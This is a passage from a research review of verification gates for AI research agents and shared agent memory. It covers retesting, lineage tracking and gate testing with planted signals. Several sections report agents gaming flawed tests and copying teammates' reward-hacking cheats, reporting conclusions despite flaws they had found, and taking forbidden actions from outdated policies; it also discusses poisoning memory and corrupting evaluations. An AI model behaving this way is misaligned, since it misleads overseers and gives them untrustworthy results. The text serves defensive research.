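A result counts as anomalous if its surprise score exceeds 0.85. Taken literally, this threshold is low, since about 40% of ordinary results would exceed it if prediction errors followed a normal distribution. This does little harm, because exceeding the threshold only triggers another measurement. The anomalous result then has to pass three checks, each less dependent than the one before on the channel (the evaluator or data source) that produced it.

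| Check | Faults it can rule out | What passing permits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same channel | Noise, a failed run | Using the result to choose experiments |
| Repeat on another channel | A fault in one channel | Proposing a new principle |
| Held-out tests by an independent evaluator | Errors tied to the original evaluator or inputs | Accepting the principle |

In the two repeat checks, the results must agree to within 0.12. If a repeat on the same channel disagrees with the original, the program uses the new value for the search but does not change the theory. A held-out test supports a principle if it shows a gain of at least 0.16, contradicts it if it shows a loss of at least 0.16, and is otherwise uninformative. To be accepted, a principle needs two supporting results and no contradicting ones. The OPERA result would have passed the repeat on its own channel and failed when ICARUS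 measured the same beam.

Passing a repeat should permit so little because a tool with a lasting fault can return the same wrong value again. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 problems and mathematical tools, then secretly replaced one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and 81.5% for Sonnet 5. When the software required the models to reconsider before finishing, both returned to 100%. But in 11 of those 55 trials, the model simply repeated the call and received the correct value, which worked only because the tampering affected a single call.

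The experiment also supports mandatory checks over optional ones. When the models could choose whether to consult a separate verifier, they consulted one in only 26 of 109 trials, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, though, so requiring models to reconsider may help less with real research.

In TRIAGE-PiEvo, only the gate can change a principle, so what enters the theory is not left to the model's judgement. Search results and verification results are kept in separate logs. The component that picks experiments reads only the search log and has no access to the gate's decisions.

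This is evidence precedence, because the kind of test determines what a result may change. The program keeps a trust score for each channel, based on how often the channel has agreed with others, but uses it only to decide which channel should check a result. The score doesn't change the thresholds. A channel that has agreed with others 99 times out of 100 still can't confirm its own anomaly, just as a notebook with an excellent record could not make the claim about the additive part of the theory.

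### Withdrawing a principle

The program keeps testing principles after accepting them, and it retracts a principle if even one held-out result contradicts it. Each principle has a pointer to the principle it refines, so when the program retracts a principle, it also retracts everything derived from that principle. For example, if it retracts "the additive raises yield", it also retracts "the additive raises yield most at 60 degrees".

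Li and colleagues tested this by inverting the objective at round 17 of 24, which made everything the agent had learned harmful. The program retracted the affected principle and its descendants in round 18. By round 23, the agent had found a candidate that reached at least 95% of the new best score, while PiEvo had not recovered.

*PACMI* (2026) applies the idea to agents' memories and traces it to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which recorded a justification for each belief and withdrew the belief when its justification failed. *PACMI* adds that a system should keep retracted records, since they can still be used to answer questions about the past correctly.

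Such a system needs to record what each verdict depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) finds that an agent that does this can be nearly as safe as one that rechecks everything, with 37% fewer verification calls in the main setting. But this works only to the extent that the agent writes down its reasons. In the *PACMI* benchmark, annotations supplied the links between records, and extracting those links from ordinary text remains future work.

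TRIAGE-PiEvo records only one parent for each principle, so it would retract a derived principle along with its parent, even if the derived principle had done well in its own tests. A single contradiction outweighs any number of confirmations. If a sound principle had a 5% chance of failing each test, it would have a 40% chance of being retracted within ten tests, and the published algorithm has no step for reinstating it. An attacker who could corrupt one held-out result could therefore remove a true principle and every principle derived from it.

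### Planted faults and planted mechanisms

Li and colleagues ran 96 tests with corrupted feedback. In 24 of them, the fault was temporary noise or a failed run. In another 24, one channel had a lasting error, such as readings 50% too high. In the other 48, the evaluator gave misleading scores for unfamiliar inputs or gradually drifted. PiEvo admitted the false evidence in all 96 tests, as did TRIAGE-PiEvo with its gate removed, but TRIAGE-PiEvo with the gate admitted none of it.

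The researchers also planted real mechanisms in 144 trials, such as a sudden jump in performance once a design variable passed a certain value. The full system accepted all 144. Without the gate, it recovered 87.5%, and PiEvo recovered 83.3%. Recovery was higher with the gate, although a gate would normally lose some true findings. Li and colleagues explain that false principles had already misdirected the ungated searches, so those agents sometimes failed to establish the real mechanism.

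In another test, the agents had an evaluator with a loophole. Increasing a physically meaningless feature raised the score above 0.90, although the true score for such designs was below 0.40. PiEvo accepted about five of these false successes per run, and the gated system accepted none. PiEvo had a higher apparent score than the gated system (0.894 versus 0.748) but a lower true score (0.435 versus 0.644).

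As with CONFIRM's controls, each type of fault in the 96 tests was one that a particular check was designed to catch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores follow from the gate's deterministic logic. The planted mechanisms were also large enough to clear the 0.16 threshold reliably.

### What each part contributes

The gate admitted no corrupted evidence in the constructed tests. On ordinary benchmark tasks, where nobody had planted the faults and some real effects were weak, the false revision rate was 4.8% and recovery was 92.4%. The 4.8% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

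Li and colleagues do not define "false revision", so the 4.8% could be the share of accepted revisions that were false or the share of false candidates that the gate accepted. They also describe the noise in these tasks as unlabelled but do not explain how they determined which revisions were false.

The comparison between versions of the gate is more informative, assuming they measured the rate the same way each time:

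| Version of the gate | False revision | True mechanisms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 4.8% | 92.4% |
| Three confirmations required instead of two | 6.5% | 71.8% |
| No retraction of dependent principles | 16.5% | 84.0% |
| No record of channels' reliability | 19.2% | 81.2% |
| One confirmation suffices | 22.4% | 89.2% |
| No held-out tests | 34.5% | 83.5% |
| Repeats from the same source count as independent | 45.8% | 78.0% |

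The version that treats a repeat as independent evidence did worst, behind even the version with no held-out tests. A biased channel will usually produce the same error again, and this version counts the repeated error as confirmation. Both versions accept results that are reproducible but do not hold in new cases.

Requiring a second confirmation cut false revisions from 22.4% to 4.8%. Requiring a third raised them to 6.5% and lost many true mechanisms. If these figures are the share of accepted revisions that were false, the lost mechanisms would account for most of the rise, because about the same number of false revisions would make up a larger share of a smaller total. The third test would then have removed almost no false revisions, perhaps because the remaining ones came from errors that the tests shared. The paper gives no margins of error, so the rise could also be due to chance.

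The gate's effect on the quality of the agent's designs is less clear. With 24 experiments per run, TRIAGE-PiEvo scored 7.5 to 11.8 percentage points higher on average than the best competing agent, depending on the language model. But it also has a new method of choosing experiments, and Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately only in shorter runs of eight experiments. In those runs, PiEvo scored 64.8% with neither change, 60.6% with only the gate, 62.7% with only the new search, and 66.0% with both. The gate therefore helped only when combined with the new search, where it added 3.3 points. Results often varied by more than that between runs of the same system.

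### The gate in other agents

Li and colleagues attached the gate to three existing agents to test whether it works outside its original system. They compared it with self-review, in which they prompted the agent to check its own work.

| | ResearchHarness | AI-Researcher | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| False admissions, agent alone | 38.4% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| False admissions, self-review | 35.2% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
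| False admissions, gate | 14.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Verified score, agent alone | 0.230 | 0.284 | 0.298 |
| Verified score, self-review | 0.248 | 0.305 | 0.321 |
| Verified score, gate | 0.328 | 0.371 | 0.395 |

The gate reduced false admissions by 20 to 24 percentage points, while self-review reduced them by about three. The gate also raised the score an outside program gave the results. With the gate attached, Claude Code scored slightly higher than TRIAGE-PiEvo itself, which got 0.382.

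The tasks came from a benchmark created by Fei, Liu and colleagues. Their earlier study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), examined 800 runs and found that in 82.5% of them the agent identified a serious flaw in its work but reported its conclusion unrevised. An AI judge labelled the runs, and the researchers consider this group of labels less certain than the others. They argue for checks that agents do not control, but did not test any.

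But this comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because the gate relies on new measurements, while in self-review the model only reconsiders. A fairer test would give the model the same repeats and held-out results and let it decide. If the model then did as well as the gate, the benefit would come from retesting rather than from taking the decision away from the model.

The tasks may also have been lighter than the original ones. Fei and colleagues allowed up to four hours for each task, and their tasks included outlining brain tumours in MRI scans. Li and colleagues report average runtimes of 98 seconds or less.

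The gate used 51% to 56% more tokens than the agents alone and took about 50% longer. It used only about 15% more tokens than self-review. Inside TRIAGE-PiEvo, it added 14% to the runtime. This overhead is small because the experiments were computer calculations. A result that goes through every check needs at least four further measurements (one repeat, one on another channel and two on held-out cases), which could take days in a chemistry laboratory.

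### Channels that share a fault

The value of retesting depends on what counts as independent. Li and colleagues require that the evaluator share no memory, stored results or random seed with the system that generated the claim, and that it use inputs that system has not seen. These conditions separate the computing processes but not necessarily their sources of error. Two evaluators trained on the same poisoned dataset could satisfy them, as could two instruments calibrated against the same contaminated sample.

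A better definition of independence comes from epidemiology. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) recommends combining methods whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Agreement is especially convincing when the biases would push the results in opposite directions. To retest the additive, one team could weigh the product, which would overstate the yield if solvent remained, and another could use a method that tends to miss some of the product, which would understate the yield.

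In the 48 stress tests with a misleading evaluator, the original and second channels were trained on the same kind of data. Both gave the same false result, so it passed both repeat checks. Only the held-out test stopped it, because the held-out evaluator did not have the same fault.

How much a second test adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose, using invented rates, that one surprise in ten is a real mechanism, and that a held-out test passes 90% of real mechanisms and 10% of false ones. One pass raises the probability of a real mechanism from 10% to 50%. If the tests make their errors independently, a second pass raises it to 90% and a third to 99%. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 50% however many tests the claim passes. The gate accepts the claim after two passes, whether the probability is then 90% or 50%.

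Measurements of language-model judges show how far real checkers can be from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found that their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On one set of questions, their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, when independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The usual formula for *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

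effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ].

For Kohli's judges, ρ was 0.39. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models from different companies, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In the calculation above, that correlation would lower the probability after two passes from 90% to about 60%. Retraining the same model with a different random seed did not remove the correlated errors either. Instruments and simulators may share fewer errors than language models do, but only measurement can show whether they do.

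Trust scores can make a shared fault worse. TRIAGE-PiEvo raises the scores of two channels when they agree and lowers both when they disagree. If two channels share a fault and a third is sound, the faulty pair will gain trust by confirming each other, while the sound channel will lose trust whenever it contradicts them. The program picks the most trusted channel for the cross-check, so it will tend to check one faulty channel against the other. Their agreement then looks like independent support, as copies of one claim can in a shared store.

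An honest evaluator can also reach a wrong verdict if the agent chooses what information the evaluator receives. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) studied a program that checks whether a list of possible equations contains the one that governs a simulated system. The program receives only a numerical summary of the simulation. In one case, it identified the right equation from a summary with 25 points in time, but reported that the equation was not on the list when the summary had seven. The number of mathematical probes used in the summary also changed, but the data and the program were otherwise the same.

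The researchers then chose summaries by a score that rewarded decisive verdicts, and the program wrongly rejected the list in all 1,500 cases where the list contained the true equation. Claude models that chose the summary themselves caused 2 to 7 wrong verdicts in 180 cases when prompted for accuracy, and 102 to 174 when prompted for a high score.

Requiring four summaries to agree reduced the errors to 3 in 1,800, but left about a fifth of the cases undecided. On another set of 900 problems, the same rule left 255 undecided, while a single detailed summary, fixed in advance, gave the right answer every time. The four summaries overlapped, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the held-out cases before the run, so the agent cannot choose favourable ones.

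Choosing the test cases before the run does not help if somebody has already altered them. If half of the doctored file of additive yields were reserved before the run and given to a separate evaluator, it would meet Li and colleagues' definition of independent, held-out evidence and still support the false claim.

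## Shared agent memory: ranking evidence by its source

A team of agents can't remeasure every claim in its notes, so it often has to judge a claim on the evidence it already has. Counting how many agents make the same claim can be badly misleading in a shared store, where agents read one another's entries before adding their own.

### How one source becomes three

Suppose three agents share the notebook about the additive. The first reads on a web page that the additive raises yield by 12% and writes this down. The second reads the entry and writes that yield improves by about an eighth. The third reads both and records that two analyses found a gain. The notebook now has three entries, all based on one web page.

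A fourth agent then measures the yield and finds no gain. Suppose that each source is right 80% of the time, and that a gain and no gain were equally likely beforehand. Each independent source then multiplies the odds of what it reports by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the three entries reporting a gain are counted as independent sources, the odds of a gain are 4³ / 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the web page behind them is counted only once, the odds are 4 / 4 = 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

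This correction requires knowing each claim's lineage, meaning which other claims agents copied or derived it from. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Memory Majority* that the error can otherwise grow, because a team may write a false majority's conclusion back into its memory, where it counts as further evidence.

Votes can be more reliable if agents cast them before reading one another's work. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, when one of three agents had read a false passage, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among agents that had not communicated. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded others. But when most of the agents were misinformed, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the vote.

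### Six agents, a store and a reader

Li, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure what happens after a false claim enters a shared store. Six agents work for six rounds. In each round, an agent reads the store and any documents assigned to it, then proposes claims and cites the documents and stored claims they are based on. A policy determines which claims enter the store. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store.

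The scenarios are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and where each document came from. In one scenario, an agent receives a web text saying that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and a second agent receives a web text naming Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official register that confirms Kyle's appointment.

The researchers compared several policies, including these four:

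- **Majority vote** accepts a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. Despite the name, one document is enough.
- **Independence vote** requires two supporting documents, after merging those with nearly identical wording.
- **LLM judge** gives a model the claim, its cited documents and the stored claims, and asks for a decision.
- **Source-type rule** accepts a claim only if it has recent support from an authoritative type of document, such as a register, and nothing contradicts it.

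The source-type rule is a simple form of evidence precedence because a claim backed only by web text can never enter the store, no matter how many agents repeat it.

### Which claims entered the store

Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations with each of four models, using the same model for the agents, the judge and the reader. The table gives the share of false claims accepted, then the share of true claims accepted.

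| False / true claims accepted | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% / 96% | 65% / 46% | 11% / 10% | 67% / 53% |
| LLM judge | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% | 32% / 32% | 47% / 44% |
| Independence vote | 31% / 13% | 26% / 12% | 12% / 5% | 25% / 11% |
| Source-type rule | 16% / 48% | 15% / 46% | 14% / 13% | 12% / 35% |

None of the judges accepted a noticeably larger share of true claims than of false ones. The Qwen judge accepted everything. The judges' prompt was short and did not mention copying, so a better one might have helped.

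With every model, the independence vote accepted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones. This is partly due to the mix of scenarios. The vote accepted nothing in the 60 basic configurations, apparently because claims there seldom cited two documents. In the other 40, agents received pairs of documents, and 30 of those pairs supported a false claim, so false claims had more chances to pass.

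In a further test, Li and colleagues paired true and false claims with the same kinds of second document. When that document was a word-for-word copy, the independence vote accepted no claims, true or false. With a reworded copy, it accepted 72% of false claims and all the true ones. With an independent second document, it accepted 90% of false claims and all the true ones. The vote did not reject true claims more often than false ones, but it often failed to recognise reworded copies.

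Two existing tools did little to keep false claims out. Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates, absorbed 86% of the claims accepted from Llama's agents, but the store still held a false claim in 60% of configurations, compared with 63% without Mem0. A-MemGuard, which checks claims for consistency, rejected no more than 18% of false claims with any model. This kind of check can miss a false claim because the claim may be consistent with the false document it cites.

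### What the reader believed

When the store held one false claim and no true one, the reader gave the false answer in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. This is not surprising, because the reader's instructions described the stored beliefs as vetted and told it to use nothing else, and the model had no other information about the fictional county board. But a real agent that reads a specialised result in its team's notes may also have nothing to check it against, so the decision to admit a claim to the store is often the last chance to stop it.

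When a true claim appeared alongside the false one, the reader gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 tests (15%) and named both answers in another 46. All of these tests used scenarios like the county board one, where a later document confirmed the true claim, so a competing claim without such confirmation might help less.

| Reader's answers, range across the four models | False | Correct, where a true answer existed |
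|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| LLM judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type rule | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The source-type rule led to false answers in 6% to 9% of tests, which Li and colleagues compare with 22% to 47% for other policies that still answered questions. Their comparison leaves out the independence vote, which kept almost everything out of the store, and the Claude judge, which had 19% false answers but only 40% correct ones. The Llama judge is the best case for judgement, with 22% false answers and 78% correct ones, the highest share of correct answers in the table.

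The share of false claims accepted can also be a misleading measure of how well a defence protects the reader. With Llama, the majority vote rejected 89% of false claims, but the reader still gave a false answer 45% of the time. Llama's agents had proposed 604 false claims, many of them repeats, and accepting a single copy was enough to mislead the reader.

### Where ranking by source fails

In ten of the 100 configurations, the researchers labelled the reworded copy of a false claim as a register document. The source-type rule then usually accepted the claim, and the reader repeated it in 28 of 40 tests across the four models. When the researchers labelled the same kind of copy as web text, the reader never repeated the claim.

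Those 28 answers were the only false ones under the source-type rule, so the rule's error rate of 6% to 9% depends on how many mislabelled documents the benchmark contained. If half the configurations had contained a mislabelled document, the rate would have been about 35%.

The rule also fails when no authoritative source exists. In the benchmark's "mixed" scenarios, where an agent needs a background fact to interpret a later document, the source-type rule accepted nothing and the reader answered no questions correctly. Accepting everything in these scenarios with Qwen let in 15 true claims and five false ones. Much new research would have the same problem, because no official register exists to confirm a new result.

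The same evidence might support a better rule. In a separate part of the benchmark with fixed cases, two simple trained classifiers chose the right action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule and 41% to 48% for the LLM judges. However, the researchers defined the right action with a formula that required two independent sources, so the classifiers may have learned the formula rather than how to recognise truth.

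Mislabelling is harder if the label depends on how a document arrived and not on what it says. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a rule that sets

trust = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording).

A model that rated statements by their wording alone gave confident false statements an average reliability of 0.96. The rule would cap their reliability at 0.2 if they arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.2. In a simulation, 50 false statements from such a channel never overturned a belief supported by four trusted statements.

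But a claim can lose its cap if a trusted agent reads it on a web page and records it as its own note. To prevent this, the system has to keep the low rating attached to the claim each time it is reworded. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes this kind of tracking but does not implement it. The tracking would need the same lineage records that the notebook lacked.

### What lineage would add

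To test how much lineage records could help, Li and colleagues gave the independence vote the true copying relationships, which no real policy would have. With Qwen and Claude, the vote then accepted no copied claims, reworded or not, but it also rejected every true claim whose only extra support was a copy. When the second document was independent, it accepted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones.

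Perfect lineage therefore fixes the counting error in the notebook, but it can't show whether an independent source is right. Two laboratories can make the same mistake without copying each other, which is why the retesting gate looked for channels with different faults.

Systems rarely have reliable lineage because agents don't consistently record which stored claims they relied on. The agents in the benchmark were told to name any such claim. Qwen's agents named none for their 78 claims in the basic configurations, and Claude's agents named at least one for 189 of about 500. The store can log which entries an agent reads, but not which of them influenced what it wrote next.

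A program can try to infer copying from the claims themselves. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) shows that shared errors are a much stronger sign of copying than shared truths, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time, and each question has five equally likely wrong answers. The chance that they independently give the same wrong answer is 0.4 × 0.4 / 5, or 3.2%. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the chance rises to 32.6%. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about ten, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.5.

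This method works best when two sources have answered many of the same questions and the program can estimate which answers are wrong. A research notebook may contain only a few claims on each question, and the team is still trying to establish which are true. With all three open-weight models in Li and colleagues' benchmark, a policy based on this idea made the same decisions as the ordinary independence vote.

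Lin and colleagues use lineage records as one of several clues when they estimate how many independent sources a set of memories came from. Their system can also trace a memory to its parent, but only if somebody recorded the link. They add that two memories from one source are not always redundant, since each may contain evidence the other lacks.

Another option is to send doubtful claims to a person. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested this on 120 possible memories from their own agents' work, of which human reviewers judged 67 safe to store. The published rates give these counts:

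| | Safe memories stored | Unsafe memories stored | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| Send all dependent evidence for review | 59 | 2 | 59 |
| Full system with dependency checks | 30 | 1 | 83 |

The simple rule in the second row stored almost twice as many safe memories as the full system, but also one more unsafe memory. The judge stored the most safe memories and needed the least review, but made the most errors. All three depend on a person having time to review at least 45 of the 120 cases.

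Results on outside data were worse. Qi and colleagues took 133 possible memories from public records of coding agents, and human reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically, although eleven had passed the system's verification check. Some of the rejected memories were routine test messages that a program had misclassified as evidence of success.

It is less certain how much harm copying does. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude's agents from reading the store, claims per configuration fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but false claims stayed at about 0.5. In this benchmark, the agents' copying mostly repeated falsehoods that the documents had already introduced. But the policy in this test accepted everything, so extra agreement couldn't make it accept more. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with a policy that counts support.

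### Rejected work that others can still read

A gate can reject a claim but leave it where other agents will read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar situation in which agents could cheat on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents had instructions not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

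Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read each submission before it entered the record. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated, so rejecting nearly every cheat did not stop the method from spreading.

The label did affect how often agents copied a cheat. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission to cheat, and that any visible cheat also shows them code that passes. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

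These were programming problems, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. A false finding also differs from a cheat because an agent may repeat it without breaking any rule. The closest research equivalent might be a rejected analysis that shows other agents which data to leave out to get a significant result. Nobody has tested whether such an analysis spreads in the same way.

The problem also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheating also spreads through shared memory. In its tests, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Separate verifiers blocked most of those cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

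### Should a rejected claim be hidden?

Vaid's results support removing rejected work from the record, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research. The best evidence that hiding works comes from *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which studied memory systems that mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it. The researchers stored an old policy, such as permission to send personal data to outside vendors, alongside a newer one that forbade it, then asked nine models to make a decision.

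Two systems returned both policies, one of them because the researchers had switched off its default filter. The models followed the old policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Instructing them to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%. When a filter removed the old policy before the model read anything, none of the 1,620 trials ended in the forbidden action.

This comparison may overstate the advantage of hiding over clear labelling. The models never saw the systems' "invalid" mark, so they had two conflicting policies and no way to tell which was current. Vaid's agents could see the label, but the experiment had no condition that hid the rejected work. A direct test would take the same rejected claim and show it to some agents with a clear label, show it to others with the reason for its rejection, and hide it from the rest.

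Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that can keep rejected information in an audit store but prevents agents from using it as a premise for their work. They tested it on agents that return to a team after an absence with partly outdated notes. In one set of tests, clearing all the old notes removed the valid information along with the outdated, while TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the outdated information. In another set, where the updates explicitly identified what they replaced, TRACE had no consistent advantage over ordinary storage.

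An audit store also lets a gate detect when an agent proposes a rejected claim again, without showing the claim to the other agents. The gate would also need to detect reworded versions, which the independence vote failed to do.

The main danger is that a gate will hide a correct claim and keep a wrong one. None of the policies in Li and colleagues' benchmark ever withdrew a stored claim, so all 1,695 false claims they admitted stayed in memory. A gate that hid any new claim conflicting with such a store would protect those errors. An early version of Shen and colleagues' filter had a similar problem. It used the order of search results to guess which of two conflicting policies was older. On a system that supplied no dates, it hid the current policy and kept the outdated one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. When the final version can't tell which policy is older,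 it shows the agent both and reports the conflict.

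## How to test whether a gate works

Shen and colleagues had written the policies themselves and knew which was newer, so they could tell that an early version of their filter hid the current ones. A research team rarely knows the right answers in advance, so if a gate rejects most of its agents' claims, the team can't easily tell whether the gate is stopping errors or discarding discoveries. Testing a gate therefore requires claims already known to be true or false. It also requires a fair comparison, because a rule that accepts fewer claims will usually accept fewer false ones.

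*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) reports such a test on rules that decide which stock-trading strategies to adopt. The test did not involve a language model, but, as with an agent that has tried many hypotheses, the best result may only be the luckiest.

### Planted signals and a weighted coin

In the simplest version, each simulated run contained 40 trading strategies. Thirty-five produced random daily returns that averaged zero. The other five were planted true signals, which Zheng created by adding a small constant gain to the random returns. Zheng described their strength by the expected t-statistic (the average gain divided by its standard error) over 322 days of training data. The luckiest of 35 useless strategies typically reaches a t of about 2, so a true signal is hard to pick out if its expected t is 1 and easy if it is 4.

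Real trading records would have contained too few trades to answer the question. A strategy that holds each investment for at least 30 days makes at most 13 trades in 322 days, and Zheng calculates that confirming even a fairly large gain would take 93 trades.

Zheng compared three ways of choosing a strategy:

- **Search** always adopts the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by its volatility.
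- **The gate** adopts the best strategy that passes four criteria, or nothing if none passes. The strategy must make money in at least three of four sub-periods, still make money without its five best days, have enough data for the size of its gain, and have a Sharpe ratio too high to be the best of 40 lucky tries.
- **Random acceptance** takes the search's choice and tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to adopt it. The weighting makes it adopt as often as the gate does.

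The key control is accepting strategies at random. On average, this leaves the share of adopted strategies that are false unchanged, as randomly discarding the LLM judge's claims did in the earlier example. If the share is just as high with the gate, its criteria are no better than chance.

Zheng's first two attempts at a control failed. One adopted the best strategy among those whose Sharpe ratio ranked above a cutoff. The strategy the search picks always ranks first, so this control made the same choices as the search. The other kept a few strategies at random and adopted the best of them. It always had something to adopt, so its adoption rate was always 100%. A useful control must be able to adopt nothing, and the experimenter must be able to set how often that happens.

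### When the gate was worth having

The best evidence comes from a more realistic version, in which each strategy's return was the average return of 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds plus a part of its own. Zheng ran it 400 times at each signal strength, and the published rates for one of the two noise levels give these counts:

| Expected t of true signals | Search, true / false | Gate, true / false | True findings lost per false one avoided |
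|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 245 / 155 | 5 / 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.51 | 325 / 75 | 28 / 1 | 4 |
| 2.51 | 392 / 8 | 155 / 0 | 30 |
| 4.00 | 399 / 1 | 393 / 0 | 6 |

When signals were weak, the gate adopted a strategy in only 1% to 7% of runs, but it was nearly always right. At a t of 1.51, it made one error in 29 adoptions, whereas the coin would have made about five. When signals were strong, the search rarely went wrong, so the gate had almost nothing to prevent. Zheng calls the gate pure overhead above a t of about 2.5.

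The last column shows how many times more harmful a false finding must be than a missed one for the gate to be worth using. At a t of 1.51, the gate lost 297 true findings and avoided 74 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false finding does more than four times as much harm as a missed one. Zheng does not quantify the harm of either error.

The simplest version of the experiment is weaker evidence than Zheng's summary suggests. At the weakest setting, a t of 0.72, the results table gives the gate an FDR of 40%, apparently from two errors in five adoptions, although the summary says the gate reduced false discoveries to zero when signals were weak. Random acceptance happened to be wrong every time it adopted, so Zheng reports a 60-percentage-point advantage for the gate. In the long run, random acceptance must have the same FDR as the search, which was 59%. Against that rate, the gate's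 advantage is 19 points, which could easily be luck with only five adoptions.

Beating a coin is also a fairly weak test. Zheng uses the coin to distinguish a gate that carries information from one that merely sets a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold would beat the coin too, because true signals tend to have higher t-statistics. Under the simulation's assumptions, a single rule that adopted the search's choice only if its t exceeded about 3.8 would have adopted it in roughly 5% of runs at an expected t of 1.44 and 62% at 2.87. The gate adopted it in 4.7% and 60.3% of runs, respectively. The four criteria may therefore be equivalent to one high threshold. Adding a second control that uses a single threshold, set to match the gate's adoption rate, would show whether the other criteria add anything.

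Anyone with a gate's rejections sorted by truth can make the comparison with a coin. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) gives such counts for a verifier that checked the finished work of customer-service agents:

| | Verifier rejected | Coin at the same rate would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, wrong outcomes | 83 of 137 | 59 |
| Retail, correct outcomes | 16 of 92 | 40 |
| Airline pilot, wrong outcomes | 25 of 41 | 23 |
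| Airline pilot, correct outcomes | 7 of 17 | 9 |

The verifier caught 61% of wrong outcomes in both settings. In retail, that was far better than chance. In the airline pilot, it also rejected 41% of correct outcomes, so it did only slightly better than chance, and the difference could be due to luck.

### A gate that rejects everything

An early version of Zheng's gate adopted nothing, even when the planted signals were strong. It calculated its criteria from each strategy's total return, which includes market movements. The market's daily standard deviation was 0.0208, and the strategies' own was 0.007. Market noise therefore made the total return about three times as variable as the strategy's own return, and a true signal with a t of 4 had a measured t of 1.3. The criterion that corrects for 40 tries rejected every true signal at every strength Zheng tested. When Zheng subtracted the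 market return before calculating the criteria, the gate adopted a true signal with a t of 4 in 98.3% of runs.

The fault caused no crash or error message. The output showed only that no strategy had qualified, which a user would probably take to mean that the strategies were poor. A test with only false claims would have given this gate a perfect score, but the planted true signals exposed the fault. Zheng recommends reporting, for each criterion of every gate, how often it rejects known true signals and how often it rejects noise.

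A gate can come close to rejecting everything without any mistake in the code. When *CONFIRM* lowered the power gate's reference difference from 0.3 to 0.1 standard deviations, the system accepted 14% of literature-supported claims instead of 41%. It accepted none of the 150 flawed controls at either setting, so the controls alone would not have revealed this drop.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a similar fault in gates for customer-service agents. The gates were supposed to prevent forbidden changes to a database, such as cancelling a flight when the airline's policy does not allow it. Without gates, agents made such changes in 11.1% of episodes, and adding gates did not reduce this rate significantly. Im traced individual episodes and found that the gates were rejecting valid requests because they checked them against a summary of the evidence that omitted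 the order's status and the customer's proof of identity.

### Abstaining instead of judging

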